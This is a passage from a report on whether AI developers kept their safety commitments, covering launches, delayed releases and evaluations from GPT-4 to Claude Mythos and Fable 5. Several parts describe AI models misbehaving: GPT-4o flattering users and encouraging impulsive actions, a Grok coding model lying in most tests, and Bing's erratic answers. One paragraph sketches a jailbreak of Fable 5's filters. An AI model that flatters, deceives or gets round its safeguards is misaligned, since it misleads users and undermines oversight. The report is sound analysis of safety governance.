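OpenAI's reply is stronger than Google's. OpenAI's promise at the White House covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". GPT-4.1 beat some of the company's existing models, particularly at programming, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available, and OpenAI's own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI probably didn't break its promise, although it departed from its usual practice. Its release of Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, is harder to defend because, as Nolan and Kahn noted, OpenAI published the system card weeks after the launch.

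When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a fuller explanation. He said the model introduced no new ways of interacting and did not surpass o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, in intelligence, so the safety considerations were "substantial" but different from those for frontier models. The same day, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for its internal test results, and promised to publish them more often, according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. The criticism may have prompted this, though OpenAI presented the hub as part of a general effort to be more transparent.

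A reporting duty that covers only frontier models leaves a large gap. A developer need not publish a report on a cheap model slightly less capable than its best one, even if far more people use the cheaper model. The same applies to many products built on existing models. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents, only four of which had their own system cards. The developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no data from outside testers. Many of these omissions break no promise, because companies may have agreed to publish only a card for the underlying model.

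### Grok 4 and what xAI did next

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The company had made the same promise of "public transparency" in Seoul as Google. SaferAI adds that xAI's framework committed it to sharing the results of its evaluations.

Researchers at rival companies objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Competitors have an interest in criticising xAI, but anyone could confirm that the report was missing. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, about six weeks after the launch.

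xAI's completed framework, with its 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK benchmark, bears the same date. About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking came in at 49%, just within the limit.

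This is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare a release with a number the company set for itself. Because the company had set that number, the exception was obvious, but it went ahead with the release anyway.

xAI's reporting has since improved. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers malicious use and loss of control. It also assesses, as the company's framework requires, whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute still found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. Publishing a card is much easier than letting its results delay a product.

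### The lapses Anthropic reported about itself

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed occasions when it had not met the letter of its rules. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. Staff had lacked clear guidance on how and where to record changes to the provisional tests named in the policy. In some tests, they might have got slightly better results from the model if they had used standard techniques, such as letting it reason step by step before answering.

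Anthropic concluded that all of this posed minimal risk. It said staff had spent the three extra days improving the evaluations, the replacement tests were more accurate than the provisional ones, and its models were still well short of the thresholds. This is plausible for the delay, which postponed the result without changing it. The weaker testing methods are more worrying, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full capabilities can make it look safer than it is. The margin Anthropic described makes a serious error unlikely here, but the same shortcut would matter much more with a model close to a threshold.

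Anthropic concluded that it needed to track compliance better and that the policy should be more flexible. The new version lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed testing, but the change also made the rule easier to follow.

Self-reporting gives outsiders facts they couldn't get otherwise, since nobody outside Anthropic would have noticed a three-day delay. It is also evidence that someone in the company compares its conduct with its rules. But it can't show that the list of lapses is complete or that the company has judged its mistakes fairly. It also doesn't make sense to rank companies by how many lapses they admit, because a developer that reports none may have followed every rule or may never have checked.

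The decisions that matter most may not appear in a list of reported lapses. Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, said Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. If it had, it would have recorded the model as below the threshold, required no further safeguards, and had no lapse to report.

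## When has the launch date won over the safety review?

When a company cuts a safety review short or skips it, outsiders usually find out from employees, many of them anonymous, or from the company itself after something has gone wrong. Four episodes between 2022 and 2025 are documented well enough to examine. A company seems to have broken a written rule in only one of them. In the others, the rule was loose, the company loosened it, or no rule covered the problem that came up.

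### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a process for reviewing powerful new models through a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in an October 2023 document that the two companies had agreed on levels of ability that triggered a review before a model's first release. It listed GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, among those they had reviewed.

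Daniel Kokotajlo resigned as a governance researcher at OpenAI in April 2024. That June, in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had heard second-hand that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

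Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw disputed this, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. If the joint board's process dated from 2021, it is unclear which predecessor he meant, though the board may have changed its name. In February 2023, Microsoft had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out in 2024 that the Bing test was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and that Microsoft denied it.

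Later accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's book, states that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell his board. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that Microsoft eventually confirmed the test. It also quotes Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, as saying the incident was "kind of completely ignored". The confirmation rests on Madhyamam's report alone, but it fits what Hagey and Hilton describe.

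Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot more widely in February 2023 even though it already had some evidence that the chatbot behaved oddly. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered this behaviour in a test months earlier. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Apparently nobody had to resolve the problem before the launch, and the chatbot was soon telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

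There were other disputes about the joint board's approval. By Hagey's account, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth.

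In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. According to the Piedmont Exedra, the lawyer put this to an expert on nonprofit governance, who replied that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The expert was assuming the allegation was true and had no knowledge of his own about it. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the safety board reviewed the model.

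Neither company appears to have announced a change to the joint board's powers in response to the India test. In its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft said it had continued to review products before deployment. OpenAI set up its own procedure, with the Safety Advisory Group, in December 2023.

### Google's faster approvals after ChatGPT

In 2022, Google had language models about as capable as ChatGPT's but had mostly kept them from the public. About four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Zoubin Ghahramani, a research leader at Google, told the Associated Press that Google was holding back because it would not be responsible to let people produce material "en masse without any controls" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

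*Google vs chatgpt ai replace search reputational risk* (2022) reports that in December, chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI work, gave a more commercial reason, saying Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". Google's 2018 AI principles set no minimum standard for release, so its caution depended largely on what its leaders thought was at stake. A company that holds back a release to protect its reputation may go ahead once it thinks falling behind a rival would hurt its reputation more.

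Google's leaders changed course within weeks. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned for several meetings that December and approved plans to add more chatbot features to the search engine, two unnamed people told the New York Times in an article carried by the Deccan Herald. The newspaper also saw an internal presentation about how Google would approve new products. According to the Khaleej Times version of the article, a fast-track route called the "Green Lane" pushed the staff who checked AI products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Teams building AI would get ways to conduct their own reviews, and the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take.

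The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) separately interviewed six current and former Google and Meta employees, some of them anonymous. Its report also described the "green lane", and a "code red" at Google over launching AI products. One of the six said Meta employees had circulated memos urging the company to speed up its own approvals.

The Green Lane is better documented than most claims about internal pressure, because reporters read the company's own presentation. It is evidence that Google's leaders set out to weaken the review. But neither report identifies a product that reviewers would have stopped under the old procedure, so the reports don't show whether the change let anything harmful through. Letting teams review their own work is the most worrying part, because the people with the most to lose from a delay then make the decision.

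Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel later said the company had continued to apply its review process to AI products it launched externally (quoted in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*). That is compatible with the earlier reports, because a company can review every product and still make the review faster and more lenient.

It is unclear what became of the Green Lane. Google DeepMind's later framework for severe risks doesn't cover most of the everyday harms that the fairness and ethics reviewers looked for.

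### One week to test GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was the first big trial of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was then nearly five months old. The framework required tests for catastrophic risks but set no minimum time for them, and OpenAI's leaders had already chosen a May launch date.

Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the launch date, in a report the Sun Journal republished in July 2024. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. All three spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

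A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, speaking anonymously for the company, confirmed the critics' central claim that the evaluations had taken a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but admitted that the schedule was "squeezed" and that it was "not the best way to do it".

The same representative described considerable preparation. In April he had told company leaders, including Murati, that time would be short. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff practised the procedure for a few weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

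Having the older version as a fallback was a real safety measure, because a bad test result could have changed which model the public received. But it also let OpenAI keep its launch date regardless of the results, so the review had to fit into the time left. If the new model had arrived a few days later, OpenAI would have had to cut testing further or launch the older version.

OpenAI replied publicly that it "didn't cut corners", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company had run extensive internal and external tests and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. Employees complained that the company had treated its new procedure as an afterthought. They had expected the model to pass, and none of those quoted claimed that a longer test would have found a dangerous ability. Jan Leike,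 who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, made a similar complaint when he resigned days after the launch, writing publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. In 2025, however, Windows Central reported that testers might get less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3 before its release. An unnamed tester said the company wanted the model out faster because demand was higher, and called this "reckless". If the report was right, at least some testers had no more time than testers had a year earlier, even though the model was more capable.

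OpenAI responded that its testing had become more efficient. This is plausible for automated tests, since a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. Automation helps much less with laboratory studies or with experts who need time to find out what a model can do. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of days alone whether testing got worse. They would also need to know which tests OpenAI dropped or shortened, and what the slower methods had found. The second version of the framework, adopted in April 2025, still set no minimum testing time.

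### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model "sycophantic", meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The best account is the company's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. It names no individuals, and outsiders can't check it against internal records, but it includes details that reflect badly on the company.

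OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, the company scores them using a set of "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

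The finished model then went through OpenAI's usual review. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users seemed to like the new model, but the test measured success by thumbs-up ratings, stated preferences and patterns of use. This was much the same kind of evidence that had helped to cause the problem, and a flattering model can do well on all three measures.

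Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had led to a required pre-launch test.

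OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's unease outweighed the good numbers. It launched the update, citing the positive response from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

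OpenAI doesn't seem to have broken any written rule, and a reviewer would have found no grounds in its policies for stopping the update. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The company also tested for deception and false statements, but it used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. The Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but avoiding it was not a condition of launch. The new version of the Preparedness Framework, published ten days before the rollout finished, covered only catastrophic harm.

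In its 2 May post, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. It was also adding tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some models earlier, and promised to announce even minor updates, along with their known limitations.

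This closed the gap in the list of reasons for stopping a launch, but the post doesn't say how strong a tester's doubt must be, how many testers must share it, or who decides. If the new rule had applied in April, staff would still have had to decide whether a model that felt "slightly off" was bad enough to hold back.

The quick withdrawal limited the damage, and OpenAI argues that real use will sometimes reveal subtle problems that tests miss. Finding problems after release works for flattery, because many users notice it and the company can restore the old model. It would be a poor way to discover that a model could help someone build a weapon, because withdrawing the model would not remove instructions it had already given.

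### Why the reviews gave way

Testing comes at the end of development, so if the launch date is fixed and training runs late, companies usually shorten the tests. Shorter tests tend to find fewer problems, so a tight schedule can make a model look safer without anyone deciding to accept more risk. The launch of GPT-4o is the clearest example. In Google's case, a rival's launch determined the schedule. The flattery update is the exception, since OpenAI mentions no deadline in its account, but the company still launched by default when the evidence conflicted.

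The written criteria mattered more for that update. Another month of the same tests would probably have given OpenAI more evidence that users liked the model. The testers who felt uneasy had no rule to cite, so they had to persuade someone that their impression should outweigh the numbers. In India, by contrast, a better list of risks would have made no difference if Microsoft never submitted the model for review.

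The people with doubts also lacked the power to stop the launch. OpenAI could warn Microsoft about Bing's strange answers, and OpenAI's expert testers could say that a model felt wrong, but someone else made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group couldn't stop the launch in May 2024 either, and it had very little time to form an opinion. The joint safety board had more formal authority, because Microsoft was meant to get its approval. But if Kokotajlo is right, the board didn't use that authority even after it learned of the test.

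The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 while it strengthened its security. OpenAI's September guidelines include a veto, but it applies only to training runs, and the chief executive can still overrule the Safety Advisory Group on a public release.

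## When has a developer delayed or narrowed a release?

Developers have also held models back or released them on tighter terms than they could have. Some of these decisions followed a written rule, others came from executives' judgement, and the US government made one for Anthropic in June 2026.

### Claude Opus 4 and the level 3 protections

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. Its scaling policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. All previous models had level 2 safeguards, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and guarding their files against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

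Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but its policy required the higher level unless staff had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold (*Activating ASL3 protections*). Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests related to these weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic could therefore no longer rule out that the model needed level 3.

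The main new safeguard was a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that check users' requests and Opus 4's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of dangerous material. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), staff first wrote down which uses were prohibited, which were acceptable but close to the prohibited ones, and which were clearly fine. They then generated artificial examples of each and trained the filters to tell them apart. At launch, the filters covered only biological weapons.

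The filters mainly guard against "universal" jailbreaks, which reliably get a model to answer a range of forbidden questions. Biosecurity experts had told Anthropic that making such a weapon takes many difficult steps over a long time, so an attacker would need sustained help. A single fact that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin, matters much less. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, ran slower and more accurate checks on past conversations, and hired firms to watch online forums and black markets for new jailbreaks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research.

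Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. To access the weights, an employee needs a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, this limit gives staff more time to notice a theft.

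The filters need extra computing power, which Anthropic calls "moderate" without giving a figure, and they sometimes block harmless questions. The protections also require staff. About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range the company had expected in its policy.

Opus 4 is the clearest case of a framework changing the terms of a release. Anthropic had written the rule beforehand, its test results made the rule relevant, and it cited the rule when it added the protections. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic launched the same day, offers a rough comparison. It had improved too but did not come close to the threshold, and Anthropic released it at level 2. This suggests that Anthropic was not only trying to look careful, since it could have announced level 3 for both models.

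Anthropic's safety policy did not delay Opus 4, because the company had prepared early. When it released Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it saw that its next model might come near the threshold for level 3 safeguards, and it decided to prepare them before knowing whether they would be needed. Otherwise, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or break its policy.

Anthropic also made the rule easier to meet by revising its policy on 14 May, eight days before the launch. Level 3 security no longer had to withstand "sophisticated insiders", who include employees who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The previous version had excluded only insiders who were highly sophisticated and working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but employees with this access are in an unusually good position to steal a model, and Anthropic might not have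 met the old standard on launch day.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o after finding a problem, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do that or monitor how people use it. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the developer needs to know how dangerous it could become after others modify it.

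OpenAI originally planned to release its open-weight model in early summer 2025. In June, Sam Altman postponed it until later in the summer because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing", which is not a safety reason. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again, saying that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that weights can't be pulled back once they are out.

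In its most important test, OpenAI imitated a skilled attacker by retraining gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, to be as dangerous as staff could make it. For biology, they rewarded the model for doing well on tasks related to creating threats and let it search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions in which it had to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the retrained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models that people could already download.

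Even after this training, the model stayed below the Preparedness Framework's High level in both areas. It did slightly better than existing open models on some biology tests, but OpenAI judged that releasing it would not significantly advance what open models could do. OpenAI therefore also relied on a finding about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. Three outside groups reviewed the methods, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. It released both models on 5 August, less than a month after the second postponement.

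The tests gave OpenAI better evidence for its decision, but OpenAI has not described any change to the models from the extra weeks. It had already removed some dangerous chemical and biological material from the training data.

It is unclear how far the framework caused the delay. OpenAI had to assess the model under the framework before publishing its files, and a finding of High would have required safeguards that are very hard to build into a model people can alter. But the framework sets no length for testing, and Altman explained the delay by saying that the release could not be undone, without citing a clause of the framework. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason. On the day of the second postponement, the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in not launching a weaker one the next week. There is no good evidence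 that this affected the decision, and the tests OpenAI later published are consistent with the reason it gave.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos, the main reason was the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only.

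With little human guidance, Mythos could find "zero-days", flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. In many cases it could also write code to exploit them. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so reliably, although in a test setup without some of the browser's usual defences. Outside testers found that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours.

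The simulated network in the outside tests had no active defenders, and Mythos failed in another simulation, of a network that controls industrial equipment. It also found no new way out of a well-configured, up-to-date sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program. These results are stronger evidence that Mythos could be a serious threat to poorly defended organisations than that it could break into any system.

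Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) did not require the company to hold Mythos back. None of the policy's four capability thresholds deals with hacking. Anthropic confirmed in a footnote to the system card that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had also concluded that the catastrophic risks the policy covers remained low.

Anthropic did not remove a hacking threshold that Mythos would have crossed, although the timing of version 3.0 might suggest it did. That version took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that the new version removed the policy's references to cyber operations, but add that earlier versions had only listed hacking as an ability under "active assessment" and had never made it a formal category.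 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company had still not added a hacking threshold by July.

Anthropic's legal compliance framework covers cyberattacks and may have influenced the decision, since the footnote rules out only the voluntary policy as a reason. Anthropic's stated reason was the model's capabilities and how attackers might use them if anyone could buy access.

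Anthropic also held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely or giving any partner access, the first time it had held such a review. Early signs of the model's abilities had made the company worry that it might damage internal systems.

The policy did require Anthropic to update its risk assessment, because Mythos was significantly more capable than the models in its last risk report. The system card contains the update, but *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that it came later than the policy required. If so, Anthropic fell short of the policy's reporting requirements, even though it restricted access to Mythos well beyond what the policy required.

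Executives chose not to release Mythos to everyone in April, although doing so wouldn't have crossed any of the policy's thresholds. Their judgement made up for a gap in the rules, but relying on it is worrying because different executives, or the same ones under more commercial pressure, could have chosen a general release.

### Fable 5 goes on general release

No published rule specified when the restriction could end, so Anthropic's leaders also decided that. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement about Mythos, the company released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. The public version, Fable 5, has filters, and Anthropic lifts some of them in Mythos 5, which is for selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

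When a request to Fable 5 touches on certain dangerous subjects, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The subjects include cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Blocking distillation protects Anthropic's business at least as much as the public. Anthropic set the filters to err on the side of blocking too much so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

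Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic went from treating existing safeguards as insufficient to releasing a model publicly. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. Anthropic had some evidence for that confidence, since more than 1,000 hours of outside attempts had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). In the same article, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks called the release partly "competitive, plain and simple".

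Both explanations are plausible. In April, Anthropic wrote that it would block prohibited uses, and most of the riskier ambiguous ones, in future general releases of models with strong hacking skills. Fable 5 broadly followed that plan, so Anthropic did not invent its conditions to suit a June launch. But it had set no pass mark for the filters in advance, and an outsider can't tell whether it would have waited if the filters had been somewhat weaker.

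Version 3 of the policy commits Anthropic to keeping protections at least as strong as those on Opus 4 for models that could help with biological weapons, whatever rivals do. That commitment applied to Fable 5's biology filters, but the policy contained no similar rule for its hacking filters, even though hacking was the reason Anthropic had withheld Mythos.

### The US government's access limits

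On the evening of 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order was an export control, a restriction on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply.

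National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the government's directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the danger, but officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that the method involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

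Anthropic complied but disagreed. It said that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find without any trick. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so requiring a model's withdrawal over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a large financial interest in this argument, but its point about jailbreaks is strong. The government may have had better evidence, but the letter did not include it.

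The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had first added new safeguards against cyber misuse. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the limits.

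The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first and delay the full public launch. OpenAI complied, but Altman wrote publicly that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". In June, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary scheme that lets developers offer advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

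Neither episode is evidence that an internal policy worked, though both could look like corporate caution to outsiders. The government's order was also much less predictable than a framework, because developers had no published standard to test their models against beforehand.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT raised risks that its Preparedness Framework does not cover. These included exposing children to sexual material and encouraging lonely or unwell people to become dependent on a chatbot.

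Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would permit erotica for verified adults from December. The company later moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, and by the end of the month had shelved it indefinitely, as the Financial Times reported.

OpenAI's council of outside experts on well-being had objected well before that. The Wall Street Journal reported that its members unanimously opposed the plan at a meeting in January. One warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The council could only advise, and OpenAI kept preparing the feature for weeks afterwards, though the objection may have strengthened the case against the launch.

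The age checks were a more practical obstacle. OpenAI estimates whether users are adults from how they use ChatGPT. According to the same newspaper, the system at one point wrongly classed about 12% of minors as adults, which could have given them access to a feature meant only for adults. OpenAI could have tightened the check, but it would then have mistaken more adults for minors and asked them to prove their age. OpenAI had promised to restrict the feature to adults, so it had a clear reason to wait, but it had not published a maximum error rate for launch.

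When OpenAI postponed adult mode in March, it gave mainly business reasons. It said it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as making the model more intelligent and improving its personality. It was also cutting back elsewhere and decided to close its video app, Sora. The Financial Times reported that staff and investors also had concerns about adult mode, and that OpenAI wanted to study the long-term effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment before deciding anything further.

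Business priorities fit the timing best, since OpenAI had known about the other problems for some time. The age-check errors probably explain much of the earlier delay, and they made adult mode easier to drop when the company had to choose. If the errors had been the only problem, OpenAI could have kept the plan and set a target for fixing them.

### Does restraint serve publicity or sales?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that it is extremely powerful. People have complained about this since 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that turned out to be harmless. Scarcity can also support a high price. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview had. A company short of computing power may also want a reason to serve fewer customers.

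Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that the comparison with GPT-2 fails because OpenAI acted in 2019 on a general fear of the unknown, whereas Anthropic could point to working attacks on widely used software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The announcement therefore reflected a real danger, even if Anthropic also benefited from the attention.

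The usual reply to the complaint is that delaying or narrowing a release loses the developer revenue. For nine weeks, Anthropic could not sell its best model to ordinary customers, while its competitors could catch up. Anthropic also says that many users complained that Fable 5's filters were too broad.

These costs make it less likely that the company acted only for show. It may still have had a commercial motive, because companies regularly give up sales now to build a reputation that brings in more later, and a reputation for safety is valuable to a company that sells to banks and hospitals. The argument is also weaker in some cases. OpenAI gave away its open-weight models, so delaying them a few weeks lost it no direct sales, and shelving adult mode freed staff for products it expected to be more popular.

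A developer's mixed motives matter less when a written rule applies. If Anthropic had to apply the level 3 protections, users would have got the same filters whether or not the company also wanted good publicity. With Mythos, however, the public depended on Anthropic's leaders continuing to think restraint was worth what the company gave up.

| Decision | What limited the release | Did a written rule cause it? |
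|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic added level 3 protections because it could not rule out a dangerous ability | Rule triggered |
| OpenAI's open-weight models, July 2025 | OpenAI delayed them for more tests because it could not recall the weights | Unclear: the framework required an assessment but not the extra time |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic restricted access because of the model's hacking ability | Rule silent in the scaling policy; the legal framework's role is unknown |
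| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic sent risky requests to a weaker model | Rule triggered for biology, silent for hacking |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June 2026 | The US government ordered limits on access | Rule silent: the order came from outside |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI limited it to vetted partners at the government's request | Rule silent: the request came from outside |
| OpenAI's adult mode, March 2026 | OpenAI shelved it amid age-check errors, advisers' objections and a change of priorities | Unclear: OpenAI promised adults-only access but published no acceptable error rate |

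## Did OpenAI's rules hold back its Astra models in 2026?

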